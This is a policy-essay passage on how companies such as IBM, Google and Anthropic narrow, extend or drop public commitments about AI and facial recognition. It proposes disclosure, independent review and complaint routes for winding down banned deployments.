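A company can also define the banned use narrowly. Amazon and Microsoft both restricted police use of facial recognition in June 2020. According to Wilding, in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, Amazon's ban covers US police departments' use of one feature, face comparison, in criminal investigations. Microsoft's ban covers state and local police in the United States but doesn't mention federal agencies or police abroad.

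A developer can keep extending the deadline until the extensions amount to an exemption, or it can drop the commitment before the exit is finished. If the call centre has two years left on its contract, a developer that bans emotion scoring this year and deletes the rule next year never has to end the deployment.

### IBM and facial recognition

On 8 June 2020, during the George Floyd protests, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told the US Congress that IBM would no longer offer "general purpose" facial recognition and that it opposed using any such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. One headline, reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *IBM will no longer develop facial recognition technology* (2020), reported this as a broader promise not to offer, develop or research facial recognition at all.

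IBM still had facial recognition clients, so this was a core case. ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* cites an Axios report that IBM planned to keep supporting those clients.

Three years later IBM signed a £54.7 million contract with the UK Home Office for a platform that matches fingerprints and faces. This was new business, so it is evidence of how IBM interpreted its commitment, not of how it wound down old work. The Home Office's official notice (2023) lists five stages. The third brings face matching to immigration records, and the last provides it to the police.

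IBM's spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, denied any conflict with the 2020 commitment. He told Wilding that the platform identifies suspects by checking them against a database and isn't used for mass surveillance. It can't take in video, which systems that pick faces out of a crowd normally need. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International replied that no use of *one-to-many* matching, which compares one face with a whole database, is compatible with human rights law.

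IBM has a point, because it never promised to give up all facial recognition, and checking a suspect's photograph is different from scanning a crowd. But in September 2020 IBM itself described one-to-many matching as the type of facial recognition most likely to lead to mass surveillance and racial profiling. If "general purpose" allows one platform to serve passport, immigration and police work, it is hard to see what the term rules out.

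Outsiders could have this argument only because the British government publishes its contracts. A similar sale to a private security firm might have left no public trace. The original commitment had meanwhile become harder to find. TechSpot worked out from web archives that IBM's post about it had disappeared from the company's site in early 2022.

The Home Office contract also shows how long an exit can take. It lasts five years, with options for three more, and the Home Office can then add up to two years for handover to a new supplier. If IBM promised now to leave when the contract ended, it might stay until 2033.

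### Google's deleted pledge

Google's 2018 principles ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose" was to injure people, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. Castelino wrote in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018) that it was unclear whether the principles could hold Google to account.

Google removed these limits on 4 February 2025. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, justified the change partly by saying that the technology had evolved since 2018, according to TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025). They also described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead it. The post didn't mention the old promises, and when the news agency AFP asked about them, a spokesperson referred it to the post,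 Fortune (2025) reports.

The argument about democracies is a serious reason to work with democratic governments on defence. It doesn't explain why Google could no longer rule out surveillance that breaks international norms, especially as the new principles still promise respect for international law and human rights. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), they also promise "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence. Outsiders could once point to a weapons contract as evidence that Google had broken its promise. Now they must show that Google's oversight was inappropriate, which is nearly impossible without seeing inside the company.

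Google had stopped working on Maven almost six years earlier, so it did finish that wind-down. But a wind-down protects people only as long as the company stays out of that business.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and wasn't winding down a deployment, but the case is relevant because the company changed the commitment before the most expensive parts took effect.

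Anthropic (2026) argued that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but this didn't prove they could help someone make a weapon. The US government had also moved more slowly on safety than Anthropic had hoped. And some future safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, since the research organisation RAND, which Anthropic cited, judged that protecting models from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

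Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old version distorted the company's assessment of risk. If the company declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, it might have to pause, so there was great pressure to find that the model hadn't. He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to this pressure. A strict rule on existing customers could have a similar effect. For example, a developer that must immediately cut off any customer that scores workers' emotions has a reason to decide that "patience" isn't an emotion.

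In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The critic argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another said people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but he had seen few specific examples. The old policy had an escape clause for when competitors were less careful, though GovAI notes that the clause was in a footnote.

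GovAI's analysts at first viewed the change rather negatively, but concluded that honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow. That is a good argument for changing the policy openly, but it doesn't justify having let people think the promise was firmer than it was. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

Anthropic has since slowed down without a rule requiring it to. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the chief executive announced in November that the company had delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One rise in a newly listed share proves little, but it counts against the idea that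 investors always punish caution. Lotz also reports that Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on improving later models. Outsiders can hold the company to that wait, but Anthropic still decides whether to delay training again.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened earlier commitments.

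### Would a strict duty discourage commitments?

If every new commitment had to apply to old deployments immediately, companies might make fewer of them. A developer that would have to cut off its largest customer has a reason to publish a vaguer rule or none. Karnofsky's account supports this worry, since he writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had known how hard it would be to revise.

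The size of the effect matters. Suppose 40 customers score their workers' emotions and, without a rule, 20 more would join at the start of each of the next three years. Over those three years, that would be 240 customer-years of scoring, half of it by the existing customers. The chances of adoption below are invented.

| Treatment of existing customers | Customer-years prevented if adopted | Chance of adoption | Expected customer-years prevented |
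|---|---|---|---|
| End at once | 240 | 50% | 120 |
| End after one year | 200 | 80% | 160 |
| Exempt permanently | 120 | 95% | 114 |

The one-year wind-down does best here, but ending at once would prevent more scoring unless it made the developer over a sixth less likely to adopt the rule than the wind-down would. A permanent exemption could do better than the one-year wind-down only if the developer had less than a 60% chance of adopting the rule with the wind-down. The calculation leaves out the harm a sudden ending would cause, which is another reason to allow some time.

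The opposing view is that a commitment with no effect on current business tells the public little. A developer with no emotion-scoring customers loses nothing by banning emotion scoring, whereas one that gives up paying customers shows that it is willing to lose revenue, which an insincere company would try to avoid. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recounts a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard safety policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who fund expensive training wouldn't tolerate lower returns.

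A commitment can change what happens inside a company before it reduces revenue. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's old policy with getting many departments to work on filters against chemical and biological weapons, which he believes would otherwise have been weaker. But he worked there, and outsiders would have found this hard to see.

The discouragement argument is convincing against requiring developers to end every old deployment immediately, but much weaker against requiring them to disclose what will happen to those deployments. Publishing the number of affected customers and an end date is little burden for a developer that really means to stop. A developer that wants to exempt existing customers can say that the rule covers only new ones, which gives the public a narrower but accurate promise.

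### Evidence that would let others judge

| What the developer publishes | What it could reveal | What the developer could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| A list of affected deployments, or their number | A rule so narrow that it affects almost nobody | Customers' names |
| Start and end dates | Repeated extensions | The exact time of a switch-off, if a customer might destroy evidence |
| Exceptions, with reasons | Favours to large customers | Details that identify a patient or a vulnerable site |
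| The result of an independent check | Supply through a reseller or affiliate | Raw usage records |
| A report after closure | A commitment dropped halfway | How the developer detects evasion |
| A complaint route | Forbidden use that has resumed | Complainants' identities |

A developer's progress reports should account for every customer affected by the wind-down. Suppose a developer announces that its ban affects 43 customers. It later reports that 36 have stopped, four have moved to another supplier, two hospitals have until 30 June to test a replacement, and one government department will continue until its contract expires. Readers can then ask whether the four are still scoring their staff and when the government contract ends. If the next report lists three hospitals, the developer has to explain why one was added.

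Outsiders also need to see whether the commitment itself has changed. Anthropic keeps a public log of every version of its safety policy, with reasons for most changes (Anthropic, 2026), which is much better than silently removing an old pledge from a website. But the log has marked-up comparisons only for some smaller revisions, not for the complete rewrite in February 2026, and the announcement of that rewrite didn't mention that the company had dropped its pause commitment. A short list of the promises a company has dropped would help outsiders more than a marked-up copy of a rewritten document.

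An independent reviewer should be able to send test requests, read billing records and question sales staff. Billing records matter because a customer that has officially left may reappear under a reseller's account. Microsoft's first review of its work for the Israeli military shows that hiring an outside firm isn't enough if the reviewers don't learn what local staff know. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. His proposal concerns the safety of AI development, but similar access would suit a wind-down reviewer.

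The developer shouldn't choose the reviewer alone. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from management and helps choose the company's board, has had the power to approve the reviewers of the company's risk reports and to request a review. Even so, GovAI observes that Anthropic largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress. In September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed with the White House to a plan that includes independent audits, but the commitments are only "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

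The report after closure should admit any failures. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of safety tests three days late and had left standard techniques out of some tests. These were small lapses, but readers have more reason to trust a company that reports such lapses than one that reports none.

The developer has to accept complaints from people who have no contract with it. A call-centre worker may be the first to notice that supervisors still have the scores. To complain, the worker needs to know which company supplies the model and be assured that the company won't pass their name to their employer.

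### What a developer may keep secret

Anthropic says it may remove material from its published risk reports for reasons of legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety or privacy. All four could apply to a wind-down. For example, a developer shouldn't reveal a weakness in a hospital's systems or explain how to get around a new filter.

Confidentiality usually justifies withholding a customer's name, but it seldom justifies hiding that an exception exists. Even security work doesn't always require complete secrecy. The Home Office, for example, published the price, length and purpose of a contract for a police system. If only one customer is affected, publishing the number of affected customers may identify that customer. In that case, the developer could combine several wind-downs in one report or publish the details after the service has ended.

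When a developer withholds something important, the reviewer should see the full version and state publicly whether the withheld parts change the conclusion. Anthropic's policy provides for such a check, but only for extremely capable models, and only if the company decides it has removed a significant amount of material. Without this check, secrecy can also hurt a company that behaved well, because outsiders can't give it credit for evidence it withholds, such as Telenor's assessments of the Myanmar sale.
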